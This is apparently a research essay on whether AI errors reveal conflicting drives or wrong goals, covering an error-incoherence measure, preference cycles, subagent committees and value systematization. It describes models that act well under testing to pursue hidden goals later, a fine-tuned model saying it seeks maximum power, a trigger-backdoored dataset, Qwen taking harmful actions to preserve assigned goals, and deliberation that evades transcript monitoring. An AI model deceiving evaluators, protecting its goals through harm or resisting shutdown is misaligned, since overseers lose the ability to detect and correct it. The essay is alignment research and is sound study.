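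Setting a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but natural variation in reasoning length had a much larger effect. Averaging several attempts worked better than setting a model to reason for longer. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if a model is right half the time on every question, averaging ten attempts lowers its variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

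### Scatter without a second drive

An agent with one goal can still produce more scattered results on longer tasks, because small random errors add up. Suppose a model consistently aims at slightly the wrong point, with a squared bias of 1, and each step adds 0.1 to the variance of where it ends up. After 10 steps, its error-incoherence, the share of its expected squared error that comes from variance, is 0.5. After 100 steps it is 0.91, even though the model has had the same single goal throughout.

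In practice, errors also tend to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that when an agent departs from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart as well. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. It attributes many of these failures to randomness in how the model samples each action, which would also make outcomes vary for an agent with a single drive.

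### Larger models

Results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were more consistent on the easiest questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become more scattered with size on the hardest questions.

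Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the raw data and found that the measure itself could produce this trend. They took the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and calculated four other measures:

- the entropy of the model's answers
- how often two answers to the same question differ
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
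- how often the model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right

All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, and did so on GPQA as well.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. The smaller model is always wrong on 50 of 100 questions and right 80% of the time on the rest. The larger model is always wrong on 10 and right 95% of the time on the other 90.

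| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60% | 14.5% |
| Answers that differ from its most common one | 10% | 4.5% |
| Variance | 0.08 | 0.043 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The larger model changes its answer less than half as often as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence score is more than twice as high because it avoids most of the smaller model's consistent errors. The score may still be useful for finding out what kind of error remains, but it doesn't mean that the larger model is more erratic.

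The KL version exaggerates this effect. Graham and colleagues ran some made-up answers through the original code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.0, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that split its answers evenly among three options scored 0.94, slightly less than the one that was nearly always right.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But these networks always took their most probable step, so the same starting point would always have led to the same result. The variance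 came from the 4,096 different starting points, not from inconsistency between repeated runs.

### Two systems that are wrong half the time

Scattered errors and conflicting drives can each occur without the other. Two systems can each get half their answers wrong and differ in error-incoherence. If a system is always wrong on the same half of the questions and always right on the rest, its variance is zero on every question, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its error-incoherence is 0.5.

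Now suppose a model has one drive to answer accurately and another to agree with the user. The second determines the answer whenever the user states an opinion, and half the questions come with a mistaken opinion. The drives conflict on those questions, but the same context always produces the same outcome, so the model behaves exactly like the first system. The table compares it with three other systems, using squared error.

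| System | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drives, with the context deciding which one wins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One proxy goal that gives the right answer half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two evenly matched drives, both active on every question | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No preference, so it guesses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A mixture of drives and a single proxy goal can both produce a score of 0, and a score of 0.5 can come from either conflict or ignorance. Shard theory predicts drives that depend on context, so the mixture it describes could easily fall in the first row.

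Repeated runs would still be informative in the maze experiment, where the researchers ran each maze only once. Thirty runs per maze would give the network an error-incoherence score between 0 (if each maze fully determined the outcome) and 0.714 (if the mouse's chances were the same in every maze). The score wouldn't show why the errors were consistent or scattered.

The measure also uses only the final answer. If Claude Opus 4.6 had submitted 48 for the area of the triangle in every run, the measure would have been 0 for that problem, however much the model switched back and forth between answers in its reasoning.

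### Whether the errors say anything about goals

In the first version of the paper, Hägele and colleagues called their measure simply "incoherence". They concluded that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper gives "incoherence" a technical meaning but draws conclusions as if the word had its ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, though it hardly ever fails. RobertM saw no reason to infer that such a model wouldn't coherently pursue goals of its own. He also distinguished errors caused by a lack of ability from errors caused by a tendency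 to pursue something else. A small network that can't follow an optimizer's path is statistically biased, but it doesn't necessarily have a wrong goal.

Two co-authors replied in the comments. One agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". The other apologised for the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He said RobertM's imaginary model would be in a much better position than a biased one, because any wrong goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same over time or across copies. He also argued that trends measured in small systems often extend to large ones, and said he trusts those trends more than thought experiments.

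They also disagreed about deceptive models, which behave well under testing so they can pursue their own goals later. The second author said that such a model would count as biased, since it consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM answered that it would look "incoherent" but friendly while anyone was measuring it. RobertM seems right, because the deception would add to the measured bias only if the test included a situation in which the model acted on its real goal. On a science exam, for example, its errors might be honest mistakes.

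One commenter made a better case for the measure. A system that plans well but has the wrong goal usually has no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Scattered failures are then some evidence against this kind of misalignment. Another commenter pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

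Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge there that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. In the paper, they add that when developers train a model toward the wrong objective, the resulting bias may make up most of the error as other errors shrink. The measure therefore gives little reassurance about the systems people worry about most, which are highly skilled and whose remaining errors come from a wrong goal.

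### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. Graham and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but used a different measure, so their study is not a replication. To rule out changes of answer caused by ambiguous questions or indifference between the options, they wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear right answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions.

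The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, their answers took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues caution that they chose questions on which developers want consistent answers, and that 20 samples can miss rare behaviour.

Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When it was asked whether it had goals its developers didn't intend, its answer in one run was that it sought maximum power and influence. In another, its answer was that it wanted to make the world a better place, even if that meant breaking rules. Graham and colleagues suspect that the original model's harmless tendencies were still active and mixed with the new ones. If so, the two sets of tendencies together produced obvious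 inconsistency between runs. But they didn't examine the model's activations, and the extra training had also lowered its score on school maths problems by 16 percentage points, so some of the inconsistency could come from general damage.

The inconsistency also depended on the training data. Two other models, trained to answer economics questions with a left-wing or right-wing slant, also contradicted themselves more than ordinary models. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the models became as consistent as before. If the slant survived, the models may have learned when to use it, and an observer could no longer rely on inconsistency as a warning sign of the second tendency, even though it remained.

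A further test by Graham and colleagues comes closer to detecting drives that depend on context. They asked 20 questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. They then split the total spread of the answers in two:

H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V)

H(G) is the entropy of the positions across all the answers. H(G|V) is the average entropy within a single framing, and I(G;V) is the extra spread that appears when the framings are combined. Suppose a model always gives one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer under threat. If the two framings are used equally often, H(G) is 1 bit, all of it from I(G;V). If a model instead chooses between the two answers at random with equal probability under either framing, H(G) is also 1 bit, but all of it comes from H(G|V). Error-incoherence would miss the first model's mixture if the test used only one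 framing, but this calculation detects it.

Where answers varied appreciably, most of the variation was among answers to the same framing. But the method can detect a switch between drives only if the tester happens to vary the cue that causes it. For example, one dataset that Graham and colleagues used trains a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would have no reason to include it in any of the framings.

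## Whether capable systems settle conflicts before they show

The ordinary models that Graham and colleagues tested took a single position on most questions. Perhaps only one drive applied to each question, or perhaps the model settled a conflict between several drives before answering. A system with several drives might come to act smoothly because training penalises hesitation, because context activates one drive at a time, because the system works out a policy for its conflicts, or because self-defeating choices leave it worse off. These explanations differ on when an observer could still see a conflict.

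### Training against hesitation

An agent that keeps changing direction in a maze takes longer to reach its reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, so they strengthen whatever makes the agent commit to one direction. The agent can therefore learn to settle conflicts between its drives while it learns the drives themselves.

Suppose a system hesitates 99% of the time when two drives conflict, and each conflict in training raises the odds that it commits to one action by 1%. After about 924 conflicts, it commits 99% of the time. If only one training episode in 1,000 contains the conflict, this takes about 924,000 episodes. If none does, the odds never change. So we should expect visible conflict early in training and smooth behaviour later, but hesitation could return when an unfamiliar situation makes two drives conflict for the first time.

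Hesitation also has to lower reward for training to discourage it. A language model rewarded only for its final answer loses no reward by switching answers ten times along the way, unless long reasoning is penalized or exhausts its token limit. This may partly explain why answer thrashing survives training.

A penalty for hesitation also doesn't favour the intended drive. When going right and getting the coin earn the same reward, an agent can commit to either. Carlsmith describes a cautious view on which a trained model is a tangle of cognition that reliably gets high reward in training, and we shouldn't assume its behaviour will have a coherent direction elsewhere. The same caution applies to arbitration between drives, since success in training shows only that it works on the conflicts that came up there.

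### One drive at a time

If drives depend on context, as in shard theory, two of them may rarely be active together. A simple model shows how well this could hide a conflict. Two drives each have a strength of 5. A number x, between −1 and 1, measures how much more the situation resembles the first drive's usual contexts than the second's. A gate

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−kx))

multiplies the first drive's push, and 1 − g multiplies the second's. The difference between the pushes is then 5(2g − 1), and k determines how sharply the gate switches.

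If every value of x is equally likely and k is 2, the softmax gives no action a probability of 90% or more in 47% of situations. If k is 10, this happens in 9% of situations. A sharply gated system therefore shows almost no conflict within one context, but its behaviour changes abruptly when the context changes. During a long task that keeps moving between contexts, the system may switch back and forth even though one action has a probability close to 100% at almost every step.

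In one language model, fictional framing seems to have added a roughly constant weight in favour of refusal rather than switching off one of the conflicting drives. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose between losing a goal and taking a harmful action to preserve it, and measured how far the logit for the harmful answer exceeded the logit for refusing. Embedding 94 of these conflicts in fictional stories shifted this margin toward refusal by about 7.5. The margins with the stories still rose with the margins without them, with a slope of 1.10. If the stories had switched off one of the drives, the slope should have been flatter.

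*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that when models wrote out their reasoning step by step, they became 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical cues in the prompt, and more sensitive to risk. If context had been keeping two drives from conflicting, reasoning might therefore make open conflict slightly more likely. However, the study measured shifts in values, not hesitation.

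### From several values to one

A system that notices its conflicts could also settle them with a general principle rather than case by case. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then start lying whenever doing so would increase welfare.

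Ngo expects early AI systems to have many values, some good and some bad, and thinks extreme misbehaviour would conflict with too many of them to be likely. Systematization could remove that protection. For instance, a system that values appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over them. The conflict would then disappear because the good values would no longer restrain the system.

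Systematization could happen at a particularly bad time. Ngo says unfamiliar inputs may trigger it, and compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. If so, an observer might see a brief conflict when the system first faces a new situation, and none afterwards. Ngo also thinks the process is hard to predict or detect.

One commenter asked why a system that values X, Y and Z would start valuing a simpler W that covers all three, when it could use W as a shortcut and check back against the originals. Ngo replied that separate values are often too vague to settle a conflict. For example, many people approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley and disapprove of pushing someone in front of it, but also say it makes no moral difference whether you act with a lever or with your hands. He expects highly capable minds to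 notice and correct such problems, but he calls the theory speculative and notes that people rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food.

A system could also settle conflicts between its drives without merging them. In one version of shard theory, a planner proposes a course of action and the drives vote on each step. The planner becomes less likely to propose steps they reject, until its first proposals are good enough to pass. The conflict then no longer shows, but all the drives are still there. A probe might find them, whereas after systematization it might find only the broader value.

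Bargaining can also eliminate a drive. The same commenter on Ngo's post gives the example of a psychopath who would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public but cares more about the money and power he would lose. If his desire for the thrill is always outweighed, he can drop it without changing any decision, and there would then be no opposing drive for an internal conflict signal to measure.

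Another commenter suggests that a person settles clashes more gradually, by adding an exception for each one, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". A chess player's rules become more detailed in a similar way. If so, a short conflict would occur whenever a new kind of case comes up, and conflicts would become rarer as the exceptions accumulate.

### Paying to go in circles

The last source of pressure is the losses that contradictory preferences can cause. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $100. It swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, paying $1 each time, which leaves it with A and $97. After 33 rounds, it has A and $1.

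This is a money pump. The system loses money without hesitating because each swap follows from a definite preference, so its action entropy is zero throughout. An observer must follow at least three trades to see that anything is wrong, but can then watch the conflict recur until the money runs out or something changes the preferences.

If training included many such traps, it would reward systems for avoiding them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats the argument as describing a pressure in this direction. That pressure can still leave some contradictions in place, especially those that training never penalized.

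The evidence from language models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles were rare in the largest models they tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles when models chose between investment portfolios, but it leaves open whether this holds when a model reasons at length.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used a stricter test. If a model with one noisy ranking chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% breaks this rule without creating a cycle. Seven open models broke the rule more than noise around one ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. The violations included some cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should kill, it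 chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Newer and larger models didn't always have fewer rankings. A single ranking fitted the moral choices of Gemma 4 31B, while those of the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. But Gemma 4's judgments of jokes needed about three rankings, and Gemma 3's needed one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model and the subject. It also warns that they don't show that a model has a stable utility function, which is a single scale that ranks everything it might choose.

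### A committee that keeps what it has

A system can avoid cycling among its options without ranking every option against every other. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a two-member committee choosing a pizza, where each member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Both accept a change from plain cheese to either topping. But once they have one topping, the member who wants it vetoes a swap to the other.

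The committee's preferences are incomplete, because it ranks neither topping above the other and keeps whichever it has. It can't be money-pumped, because it never accepts a change that a member dislikes. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles.

This conflict looks like inaction to an observer. The system doesn't switch back and forth, and it can stay at a standstill indefinitely. The table shows how to distinguish the conflict from other reasons for refusing a swap.

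| System | Has cheese, offered pepperoni | Has pepperoni, offered mushroom | Has mushroom, offered pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pepperoni to mushroom | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Is indifferent between the toppings | Accepts | Either | Either |
| Committee with vetoes | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Never changes anything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A single offer wouldn't be enough, because the observer has to start the system from different positions. This is easy with pizza but often impossible with a deployed AI system.

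Inaction also has other causes. In the hardest version of the Qwen experiment, the model had to discover the conflict by reading messages in a simulated mailbox. It took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs, compared with 45.3% when the prompt spelled out the conflict. But 84% of the mailbox runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. It seems more likely that the model didn't find or understand the relevant messages than that two drives blocked each other, because the rate of harmful action fell as the model had more to work out.

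Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he argues that members with vetoes can gain by making a contract. In his new example, John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

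They could agree that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. If each step up in a member's ranking is worth 1, moving 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni gains each member 0.1 on average. By repeating such deals, the committee ends up acting on a single ranking. An observer might see some bargaining at first and smooth behaviour after that.

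The argument has weak points, several of which Wentworth lists. The members may disagree about which swaps they will be offered, and then there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. They also plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade. Even so, a designer or a training process could make the contract for them, and nobody would then see any bargaining within a run.

### Whether a system has to rank everything

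Elliott Thornley objects to the claim that capable systems must end up with a complete ranking. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviews the mathematical results cited for it and finds that none implies an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Some assume complete preferences from the start.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer it. You can't tell the two cases apart from repeated choices alone, because someone in either position may choose at random.

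A different money pump exploits these gaps. Suppose an agent prefers an egg to a slightly damaged egg, but has no preference between either of them and the album. It might swap the undamaged egg for the album, then the album for the damaged egg, and end up worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album once it has given up the undamaged egg. It never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences contain no contradictions and it can foresee the offers.

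Other researchers support part of this objection. *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that agents with incomplete preferences may make self-defeating choices but don't have to. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen later reached a similar result formally, and many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences.

This dispute has limited bearing on visible instability, because none of the systems involved vacillates. A system with a complete ranking acts on it, a committee with vetoes keeps its current option, and an agent following Thornley's policy takes the album and keeps it. But Thornley's policy needs a record of what the agent has turned down, so the maze network, which has no memory, couldn't follow it.

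Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. His training method gives agents more reward for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, to show that they have no preference about how long they last. In such an agent, inconsistency between runs would be a sign that the training had worked.

Training may also produce complete rankings for reasons unrelated to money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that developers usually collect human preferences by making people choose between two options, with no way to say that the two can't be compared. A model trained on such data may learn to pick a side every time. The paper adds that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational, so some of the inconsistency in the data may come from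 how it was collected.

### Combinations that training missed

A system that settles conflicts smoothly in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. A system with 20 drives has 190 pairs that could conflict and 1,140 sets of three. Training may cover only some of these, and a system that had learned a separate rule for each combination it met in training would have no rule for the rest. An observer might then see a conflict the first time a new combination came up.

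A system that weighs everything on a common scale has less trouble with conflicting drives, and Qwen seems to do something like this. The researchers had it compare 14 goals with each other and 18 harms with each other, then used the answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A weighted difference between the scores explained about 56% of the variation in Qwen's choices on goal-harm pairs that weren't used to fit the weights. When the researchers instead estimated a separate effect for each goal and harm from the choices themselves, the figure rose to 81%, so 32 numbers accounted for most of the pattern across 252 conflicts.

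The model's training may have included similar conflicts, so this isn't a clean test of new combinations. But the model usually made the same choice across runs, taking the harmful action nearly every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost never in 62. In the other 55 (22%), the rate was in between, so repeated runs would clearly disagree.

A system can also fail on a new combination without hesitating. If a common scale gives too little weight to a harm, the system will confidently choose the harmful option.

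### Watching a system decide

If a system has to reason to settle a conflict, an observer may be able to read the reasoning. Ngo says people who follow several moral rules can be slow to decide when the rules clash. The commenter who disagreed with him accepts that such people may hesitate a lot, but says they act in the end. Hesitation would be most useful to an observer if it lasted longer in more serious conflicts, but a long delay may only mean that two options are nearly equal.

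Developers can train models to write this reasoning down. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) includes instructions for creating training examples for a small model. In each example, the reasoning names the two conflicting values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and uses details from the request. A brief reply follows. Someone with access to the reasoning could see the conflict even if the reply didn't mention it.

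But a model can also settle a conflict without writing anything. In another part of the Qwen experiment, the researchers inserted one of the two answers into the transcript as though the model had chosen it, then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after a refusal. The model seldom reconsidered, but responding with a single tool call left it little room to do so.

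Deliberation also becomes harder to catch once a system stores the result. Ngo notes that people with a general principle can work out a rule of thumb once and then use it in most cases. Suppose the same conflict comes up 10,000 times in training, but the system deliberates only the first 50 times. A developer who reads one in 1,000 transcripts at random has about a 5% chance of seeing any of that deliberation. If the system deliberated every time, the chance would be over 99.99%.
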